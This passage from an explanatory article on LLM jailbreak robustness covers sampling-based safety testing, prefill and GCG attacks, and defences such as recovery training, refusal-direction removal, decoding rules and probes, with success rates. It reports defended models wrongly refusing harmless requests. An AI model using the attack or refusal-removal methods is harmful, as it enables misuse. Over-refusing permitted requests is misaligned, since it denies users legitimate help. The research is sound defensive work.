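| Temperature 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The figures for greedy decoding should be zero, because it involves no random choice. But a graphics processor rounds its results and may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the scores slightly. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a sentence listing a recipe's ingredients, where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny change reverses their order, and everything after that word can differ. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the same text in all five greedy runs for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 17.6%.

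The judge also caused at least 9 of Qwen2.5-7B's 81 greedy changes. The model's five answers were identical for 154 requests, but the judge gave the identical texts different labels for 9 of those requests.

For Llama-3.1-8B, a single greedy run agreed with the majority of the five greedy runs 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% at a temperature of 1.0. Greedy tests are therefore repeatable, but they can miss harmful answers that appear under sampling. A model that always refuses under greedy decoding but complies in 1% of samples would still score 100% for agreement between greedy runs.

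The changes were concentrated in unclear cases. On Llama-3.1-8B, 89.3% of requests about copyrighted material were unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label), while none of the requests about self-harm were. Larsen also estimates that an attacker would need a median of only two tries to get compliance, but that figure covers only the 454 request-model combinations, about 13% of the total, that produced compliance at least once in 20 answers. It leaves out requests where compliance is rare, which a greedy test is most likely to misjudge.

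### Does sampling help a model turn back?

The 87% chance of turning back depends heavily on the per-token chance staying at 2%. If the per-token chance starts at 2% and halves every ten tokens, the chance of turning back within 100 tokens is only 26%.

Harmful text seems to make further harmful text more likely. *Leak@k* (2025) examines unlearning, or training meant to remove particular information from a model. It gives an example in which sampling one sensitive token made the model much more confident about the sensitive tokens that followed. Unlearning is a different task from refusing, but the chain rule applies to both in the same way.

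Struppek and colleagues' tests of inserted openings, which sampled from models at default settings, are also evidence against a constant 2% chance of turning back at each token. At that rate, a model would complete a harmful answer of 300 tokens only 0.2% of the time, and five tries would produce one about 1% of the time. But the best kind of opening succeeded within five tries on over 90% of requests to several large models. The comparison is rough, because a reply can give substantial help before it turns back. Still, the chance per token on those models was probably well below 2% for most of the reply, and sampling gave them little protection.

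Randomness may help a model that is already trying to correct itself, though the evidence is indirect. *CARE* (2025) describes a defence that goes back when a reply becomes harmful and prompts the model to reconsider. Harmful replies were least common when the model wrote this reconsideration at a temperature of 1.1, and much higher temperatures made the results worse. These results measure the defence as a whole, so they don't show how likely an ordinary reply is to stop being harmful without it.

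### What a sound test reports

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed reporting an upper limit on the chance of harm instead of a single pass or fail. Their limit for yes-or-no outcomes is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which needs no assumption about how the model distributes its answers. If $n$ independent samples are all safe, the bound at 95% confidence is

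$$q \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Safe samples, with none harmful | Upper limit on the chance of harm |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

One safe sample is very weak evidence that a model will keep answering a prompt safely. Even 100 safe samples are compatible with a 3% chance of harm per sample, and at that rate another 100 samples would include at least one harmful answer about 95% of the time.

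Scholten and colleagues applied the bound to a Llama 2 model that had been trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The unlearning appeared to have worked when judged by greedy answers, but for 38% of questions the upper limit on the chance of a correct answer was above 10%. They also sampled 1,024 answers to a harmful request from each of three older chat and text models, and the average answer was more toxic than the greedy one. That comparison used only one request per model, so it doesn't show that sampling is more harmful on average. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that attack tests based on one greedy answer overestimate a model's robustness.

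The number of samples should depend on how rare a harm the tester wants to detect. Larsen recommends one sample under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and ten when combining temperatures. Those numbers are enough to find the label a model gives most often, but if a model produces harmful output 1% of the time, ten samples have less than a 10% chance of including any. A tester needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one.

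Studies should also report which judge they used. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) collected 100 answers to each of 50 unchanged harmful requests at a temperature of 0.8. When the answers were read by hand, about 42% of requests had at least one success. Three automatic judges put the figure at 50%, 80% and 100%, with the 100% coming from a check that only looks for refusal phrases.

For each request, the results of a sound test therefore include the decoding settings, the number of samples, the estimated chance of harm with its interval, and the greedy answer. For the soup model, they might be two recipes in 1,000 samples at temperature 1.0 with no top-p limit, an estimated chance of 0.2% (95% interval 0.02% to 0.72%), and a greedy refusal. The estimate can't replace the greedy answer, because if an attacker's text raised the chance of a recipe to 60%, greedy decoding could give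 the recipe every time.

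## What can bring a model back to refusing after a bad opening?

Developers can make a model more likely to return to refusing after a bad opening, most directly by training it on replies that start badly and then refuse. They can also change how a program picks the model's tokens or, in a hosted service, restrict what users write and receive.

### Training on replies that turn back

Safety training rarely includes a refusal that follows harmful text, so Qi and colleagues constructed such cases, which they call safety recovery examples. Each combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The training text consists of the request, the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and then the refusal. For the soup model, this could be a request for leek soup, the words "Chop the leeks and", and then "Sorry, I can't share soup recipes." The training minimises

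$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln P_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

The first term is the log-loss of the refusal, given the request and the harmful beginning. It leaves out the log-loss of the harmful beginning itself, so the model doesn't learn to write that text. To discourage other changes, the second term covers harmless requests $x'$ and the answers $y'$ the model gave before this training. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2. They set $k$ to zero half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise chose it at random from 1 to 100.

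In the soup model, the training signal on the later choice is $qp(1-p)$, where $q$ is the chance of a compliant opening. Because $q$ was so small, the signal was only 0.00009. A recovery example supplies the opening, which is like setting $q$ to 1, so the signal rises to 0.09.

Meta hasn't published its full training process for Llama-2-7B-Chat, so Qi and colleagues trained the finished model further, using 256 harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates before and after this extra training.

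| Attack | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inserted opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Inserted opening, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Inserted opening, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Inserted opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied decoding settings, on HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied decoding settings, on MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

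The training helped least against GCG. This may be because GCG's added text stays in the prefix throughout the reply, so it can make a refusal less likely at later tokens too. The recovery examples contained only plain requests, without such text. The training reduced the model's ability only slightly. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, a judge preferred the trained model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the training.

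Training on ordinary refusals doesn't have the same effect, even in large numbers. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same data with harmful beginnings (recovery examples) and without them (ordinary refusals). Inserted openings succeeded 86.8% of the time on the original model, 82.7% after training on ordinary refusals and 3.0% after training on recovery examples.

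Recovery training protects a model less as the harmful opening gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) started Gemma-2-9B's replies with the first 500 tokens of harmful answers. A version with recovery training refused to continue for 47.0% to 61.3% of requests, depending on the test set. The original model refused for at most 1.3%.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found much larger side effects when they repeated recovery training on other models. Llama-3-8B went from answering 98% of a set of harmless requests that sound harmful to answering 26%, and its score on a conversation test fell from 6.4 to 3.8 out of 10. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the same model wrongly refused 20.0% of a similar set after recovery training, compared with 39.5% after training on ordinary refusals. The mix of training data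 may explain much of the difference, since Xie and colleagues included 500 examples chosen to discourage needless refusals.

Coalson and Hong also partly tested recovery training against attackers who could adapt to it. They ran six attacks that work through the request. Three of these searched for new text against each defended model, so they could respond to its behaviour, but nobody redesigned the attack methods to exploit a weakness in recovery training. Average success across the six attacks fell from 10.9% to 2.2% on Llama-3-8B but only from 47.5% to 39.6% on Gemma-2-9B.

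### Refusing without the usual internal signal

Recovery training changes what a model writes, but its refusals may still depend on one internal signal. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues compared models' average activations, the numbers passed between layers, for harmful and harmless requests. They found a difference, called the refusal direction, that largely controls refusal. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. Coalson and Hong found that six kinds of jailbreak all weakened this signal, by up to 83%.

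To remove a direction $r$ of length 1 from activations $h$, a program subtracts the part of $h$ that points along $r$:

$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r$$

If the activations were (3, 4) and the refusal direction (1, 0), this would leave (0, 4).

Xie and colleagues' method, DeepRefusal, randomly removes the refusal direction during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. It selects each layer with probability 0.5, then each token within a selected layer with probability 0.5, so it alters about a quarter of all positions. The training data also include examples of recovery from harmful openings of 20 to 25 tokens. Xie and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Llama-3-8B, and the table gives the attack success rates.

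| Training | Inserted openings | GCG | Requests disguised as code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 86.8% | 24.0% | 87.1% |
| Ordinary refusals | 82.7% | 62.0% | 58.8% |
| Recovery examples only | 3.0% | 50.0% | 46.7% |
| Direction removal only | 83.7% | 50.0% | 5.2% |
| Both (DeepRefusal) | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The recovery examples provide nearly all the protection against inserted openings. Removing the direction gives almost no protection against those openings but is very effective against disguised requests. Only the combination works well against GCG. The GCG figures are less certain because the test used at most 100 requests and because GCG succeeded more often after ordinary refusal training than before it.

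DeepRefusal reduced the success rate of inserted openings to 0.4% or less on all four models Xie and colleagues tested, but disguised requests still succeeded 73.5% of the time on one of them. The training took about 45 minutes on one GPU. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75.4% to 72.4%, and its conversation score fell from 6.89 to 5.94. It wrongly refused 28.5% of harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with 20.0% after training on recovery examples alone. The wrongful refusal rate rose to 49.5% when the program removed the direction at every position instead of a quarter of them.

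Coalson and Hong try to give the model several independent signals for refusing. They call this fail-closed alignment, after the safety engineering term for a system that denies access when a fault occurs. In each of ten training rounds, a program finds a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing. It then removes that direction and all those from earlier rounds, and trains the model to refuse without them. A second term in the loss keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

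The resulting signals seem to be independent. After this training, Llama-3-8B gave harmful replies to only 1% of requests even with all ten directions removed. In a comparison version, each training round removed only the newest direction, so the model could keep relying on the older ones. Removing all ten directions from that version raised the rate to 97%.

Across five models and six attacks made through the request, fail-closed alignment reduced the average attack success rate to 1.6%, compared with 3.3% for DeepRefusal and 11.1% for recovery training. Fail-closed alignment also held up fairly well against an attacker who tries thousands of random variations of a request. After 7,200 tries, the attacker had succeeded on 14% of requests to Llama-2-7B, down from 98%, and on 12% of requests to Gemma-2-2B, down from 82%.

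Fail-closed alignment uses no recovery examples, so inserted openings test whether it protects against an attack it wasn't trained on. Coalson and Hong inserted the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant reply. The attack's average success rate across the five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but results varied widely by model. The openings succeeded at most 5.5% of the time on three of the models, but 83.5% to 87.5% of the time on Llama-3-8B, which contributes about 17 of the 21.7 points in the average.

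Fail-closed alignment also worked best against attacks through the request on Llama-3-8B, where they succeeded 0.5% of the time on average. A model's resistance to those attacks is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to inserted openings. Using direction removal alone on the same model, Xie and colleagues got 83.7%, almost the same as fail-closed alignment's result against inserted openings. Two groups using different versions of the idea thus found that it didn't teach Llama-3-8B to return to refusing. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may also need explicit training on inserted openings.

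Fail-closed alignment needs about twice as much computation per training update as recovery training. It had little effect on general ability, but Llama-3-8B answered 92% of harmless requests that sound harmful, down from 98%, and Gemma-2-9B fell from 100% to 76%. These figures may make the method look better than it is, because its training included 200 other requests from the same benchmark. Coalson and Hong ran the three searching attacks directly against the defended models, but the inserted openings were standard ones, not adapted to the defence. They tested no reasoning models, which may compute refusals differently.

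### Combining two models' probabilities

A program can also change how it picks tokens without changing the original model. Even when an attack has made a compliant first word the most likely one, refusing words often remain among the top candidates. SafeDecoding, by Xu and colleagues, raises their probability using a second model, called the expert, which is a copy of the original trained further on refusals of 36 harmful requests.

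At each step, the program lists the most likely tokens under each model and extends both lists until they share at least five. It then gives each shared token $v$ the value

$$P(v) = p(v) + \alpha\left(p'(v) - p(v)\right)$$

Here $p$ is the original model's probability and $p'$ is the expert's. The program then rescales the values to add up to 1. The rule follows the original model when $\alpha$ is 0 and the expert when $\alpha$ is 1. Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3, which exaggerates the difference between the two.

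Suppose an attacker's text has made "Chop" the soup model's most likely first token, and the two lists share exactly the five tokens below.

| Token | Original | Expert | Combined value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chop | 0.60 | 0.06 | −1.02 |
| Here | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Sorry | 0.12 | 0.70 | 1.86 |
| I | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Leeks | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.07 |

For "Sorry", the value is 0.12 + 3 × (0.70 − 0.12) = 1.86. This is now the highest value, so greedy decoding begins with a refusal. In this example, any $\alpha$ above 0.43 would be enough. Three of the values are negative, so they can't be probabilities. Greedy decoding still works because it only picks the largest value, but a program that samples would first have to replace the negative values with zero or a tiny positive number. If a user asks how to bake bread, the two models should give similar probabilities, so the rule changes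 little.

SafeDecoding applies the rule to only the first two tokens and then continues with the original model, so it slows replies only slightly. Each token took 3% longer on Llama 2 and 7% longer on Vicuna, and conversation scores fell by 5% and 1%, respectively. On Vicuna, six attacks made through the request had succeeded 40% to 100% of the time, and SafeDecoding reduced this to between 0% and 9%.

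But the defence depends on the first words determining the rest of the reply. Xu and colleagues report that in 31 of 250 replies, the model began by refusing and then complied anyway. They didn't test inserted openings, which occupy the positions the rule protects. A program could instead apply the rule to the first tokens after the opening, but the expert was trained only on ordinary refusals. If both models give "the" a probability of 0.9 after "Chop", the difference between the probabilities is zero and the rule has no effect.

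The main experiments also include no attack designed around the combined probabilities. Xu and colleagues expect such attacks to appear and suggest randomizing $\alpha$ and the number of protected tokens, so an attacker can't plan for fixed values.

*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds an expert model trained to return to refusing after a harmful opening. A small classifier first sorts each input. The system refuses clearly harmful inputs immediately and sends apparently harmless ones to the expert. For uncertain inputs, it combines the expert's token probabilities with the original model's, but uses the expert's choice wherever the two disagree strongly.

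On Llama-3-8B, this reduced the success rate of inserted openings of 10 to 40 tokens from 68.5–81.5% to 3.3–5.5%. The expert alone reduced it to 0.6% at every length, so the rest of the system slightly weakened the protection against openings, though it helped against several attacks made through the request. The full system's conversation score was 6.39, compared with 6.56 for the undefended model, and its accuracy on school mathematics was nearly unchanged.

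### Marking a new start in the middle of a reply

In safety training, refusals of harmful requests almost always come directly after the marker that opens the model's turn, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the model learns to assess harm at that point. If a program inserts the marker in the middle of a harmful reply, the model is again at a position where it has learned to refuse, and the harmful text already in the reply gives it more evidence than it had at the start. The same effect may explain why reasoning models refused late in Struppek and colleagues' tests.

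Zhang and colleagues developed two defences from this idea, together called Any-Depth Alignment. One, called rethinking, needs no training. It pauses the reply at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens. The program then copies the text so far, adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the program shows it to the user and stops the original reply. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original reply.

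The other defence doesn't wait for the model to write a refusal. The program adds the marker to a copy in the same way, but reads the model's activations $h$ at the marker and passes them to a simple classifier, called a linear probe:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training sets only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and the model itself stays the same. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on about 600,000 readings from harmless and harmful conversations, taken every 25 tokens up to a depth of 500. Its accuracy on held-out conversations was above 99.5%. Classifiers that read the last ordinary token of the reply did consistently worse. Inserting a line break instead of the marker also gave a much weaker signal, so interrupting the text isn't enough by itself.

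To test greater depths, the researchers needed long harmful answers, which well-aligned models rarely write. They therefore trained a model to comply and collected answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens. They then inserted the first part of each answer, up to 2,500 tokens, into other models' replies. For models without an outside check, they counted the defence as successful if a refusal phrase appeared within the next 50 tokens. This measure misses cases where a model switches to harmless text without refusing.

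The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B. The middle column gives the lowest and highest rates across four sets of harmful requests, and the last column gives results on XSTest, whose harmless requests sound harmful.

| Defence | Stopped after a 500-token opening | Refused or flagged on XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% to 1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47.0% to 61.3% | 12.8% |
| Model asked to judge its own reply | 95.0% to 99.2% | 20.6% |
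| Llama Guard 4, a separate filter | 91.0% to 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, a separate filter | 95.6% to 99.6% | 8.6% |
| Rethinking | 79.2% to 93.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe | 99.7% to 100% | 0.4% |

The probe stayed close to 100% on every open-weight model and at every depth up to 2,500 tokens, five times the depth of its training data. Rethinking depended more on the model's original safety training and worked less well on a DeepSeek model. The probe still worked on that model, which suggests that the model's activations contained information about harm that its replies didn't reflect. However, the probe had also learned from labelled examples of harmful text, so its success doesn't show that the model already had a complete judgment of its own. Rethinking is better evidence for that, because it involves no added training to recognise harm.

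In the last column of the table, the first two rows show the model's own refusals, and the others show false alarms by the added check. A service that added the probe to this model would still have the model's own 14.0% refusal rate, plus any false alarms. On seven ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the probe flagged at most 1.8% of replies.

Each additional check gives the probe another chance to raise a false alarm, just as each additional attempt gave the judges of attacks another chance to raise one. Zhang and colleagues counted any flag raised during a reply, so their low false-alarm rates already include this effect for replies of the length they tested.

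One probe check takes about as long as writing one token, so checking every 25 tokens adds roughly 4% to the computation. Rethinking can add up to 20%, if the model writes the full 20 tokens every 100 tokens. With either method, a user may see some harmful text between checks unless the service withholds each stretch until it passes. Zhang and colleagues found that the activations right after the request often didn't separate harmful conversations from harmless ones, so checking only at the start wouldn't prevent that.

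They also tested four attacks made through the user's request, running the probe every 25 tokens. On Gemma-2-9B, the probe reduced the attacks' average success rate from over 50% to 2%. Their main tests didn't include an attacker who tried to fool the probe, for example by searching for harmful text that it would classify as harmless. The low success rates therefore don't show how well the probe would resist an attack designed to defeat both it and the model.

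### Controls in a hosted service

A provider can stop inserted openings more simply by not letting users write any of the model's reply, as Anthropic does for some of its models. DeepSeek's own service accepted inserted openings when Struppek and colleagues tested it, and the openings worked on nearly every request.

Leading closed models can also be vulnerable when their provider lets users insert text into the model's replies. Zhang and colleagues inserted 100 tokens of harmful text into replies by Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, and the model refused to continue less than 25% of the time. Rethinking raised the refusal rate to over 95%, even with 500 tokens of harmful text. The researchers couldn't use the probe because Anthropic doesn't give outsiders access to the model's activations.

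Rejecting inserted openings takes almost no computation and doesn't make the model wrongly refuse ordinary questions, but it also stops programmers from using prefill for harmless purposes. Attackers then have to put the attack in the request itself, which is often much harder, as Wang and colleagues found on Llama-3-8B. The restriction does nothing against GCG or disguised requests, so providers also need defences against those.

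Many providers also use filters, which check requests, answers or both. One kind rejects text that is very improbable under a language model, as most of GCG's added text is. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, such a filter reduced GCG's success rate from 100% to 0% but had no effect on the other five attacks, whose text was readable. In Fang and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, GCG's success rate fell only from 42% to 33%. The filter takes little computation, but an attacker who knows about it can avoid it by using readable text.

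A filter can instead use a language model to judge whether a finished answer is harmful. This can make the system less useful if the model is too cautious. When Xu and colleagues had Llama 2 check its own answers, it flagged so many harmless ones that its conversation score fell from 6.38 to 1.31. The check also increased the time per token by 45%.

Separate filter models don't depend on the chat model's judgment, but they also make mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 13.2% of replies on a general-knowledge test. A filter that must reread the whole text also gets slower as the reply grows. At 10,000 tokens, one check took nearly half a second and 938 megabytes of memory, compared with about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes for the probe. If a service displays text as the model writes it and the filter waits for the complete answer, the user has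 already seen the whole answer by the time the filter checks it.

An attacker who inserts an opening can leave the harmful request in plain words, so a filter that checks the request on its own should catch many of these attacks. A filter that checks the request and the opening together can be less reliable. Fang and colleagues' classifier recognised most plainly harmful requests, but it often rated requests with harmful openings as uncertain or harmless. Zhang and colleagues found that activations at an ordinary token in the middle of a reply are a poor guide to harm, which may partly explain these errors.

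Some providers let customers train a hosted model on their own data, which can remove its refusals. Qi and colleagues designed a training rule to prevent this. It reduces the weight of an update to a token once the model's probability for that token has risen above the original aligned model's. The weight is

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\beta_t d_t}}$$

Here $d_t$ is the rise in the token's log-probability, and $\beta_t$ sets how strict the rule is at position $t$. The weight is 1 before training. If the log-probability rises by 2, a strict setting of $\beta_t = 2$ reduces the weight to 0.04, while a loose setting of 0.1 reduces it only to 0.90. Qi and colleagues used stricter settings for the first five tokens and 0.1 for the rest.

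After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies 88.9% of the time under the ordinary loss and 4.6% under the new rule. When the training data was school mathematics, the rule lowered final accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4% on Llama 2 but did not cause a similar drop on Gemma. The rule preserves refusals at the start of a reply but doesn't by itself teach a model to return to refusing later in the reply.

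### When anyone can run the model

Once a developer releases a model's weights, whoever runs it can insert any opening, leave out the filters and the probe, and use the original model without the expert. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that Any-Depth Alignment is most realistic where a provider controls the servers.

Defences that change a model's weights are still there after someone downloads it, so they can block a user who only inserts an opening. This has some value because inserting an opening takes little skill. But a user can also change the weights again. Qi and colleagues found that their model with recovery training was still vulnerable to further training on harmful examples, although the attack's success rate was often lower than on the original model.

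Even harmless training can undo recovery training. Zhang and colleagues trained the defended Gemma-2-9B on ordinary instructions for only 50 steps, and its refusal rate after 100-token openings fell from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had reported that recovery training made their model's safety more durable under harmless training. The results may differ because the two groups used different models and training conditions, or because other aspects of a model's safety last longer than its ability to turn back deep in a reply. The probe still stopped over 99% of such replies after 1,000 steps, but it works only if the user chooses to run it.

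A user can also alter the activations directly. After DeepRefusal training, Llama 2 still gave harmful replies to 36.9% of requests when the refusal direction was removed, though the rate was 0.2% or less on Llama 3 and Gemma. Fail-closed alignment did better in Coalson and Hong's tests on four models. With one of two versions of the refusal direction removed, the average rate of harmful replies was 2.5%, compared with 52% to 92.5% on the undefended models.

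That is a strong result against one kind of tampering, but a user with the weights can also try others, including further training, which Xie and colleagues explicitly leave out of DeepRefusal's scope. A developer also cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, so anyone with an earlier, undefended version can keep using it.
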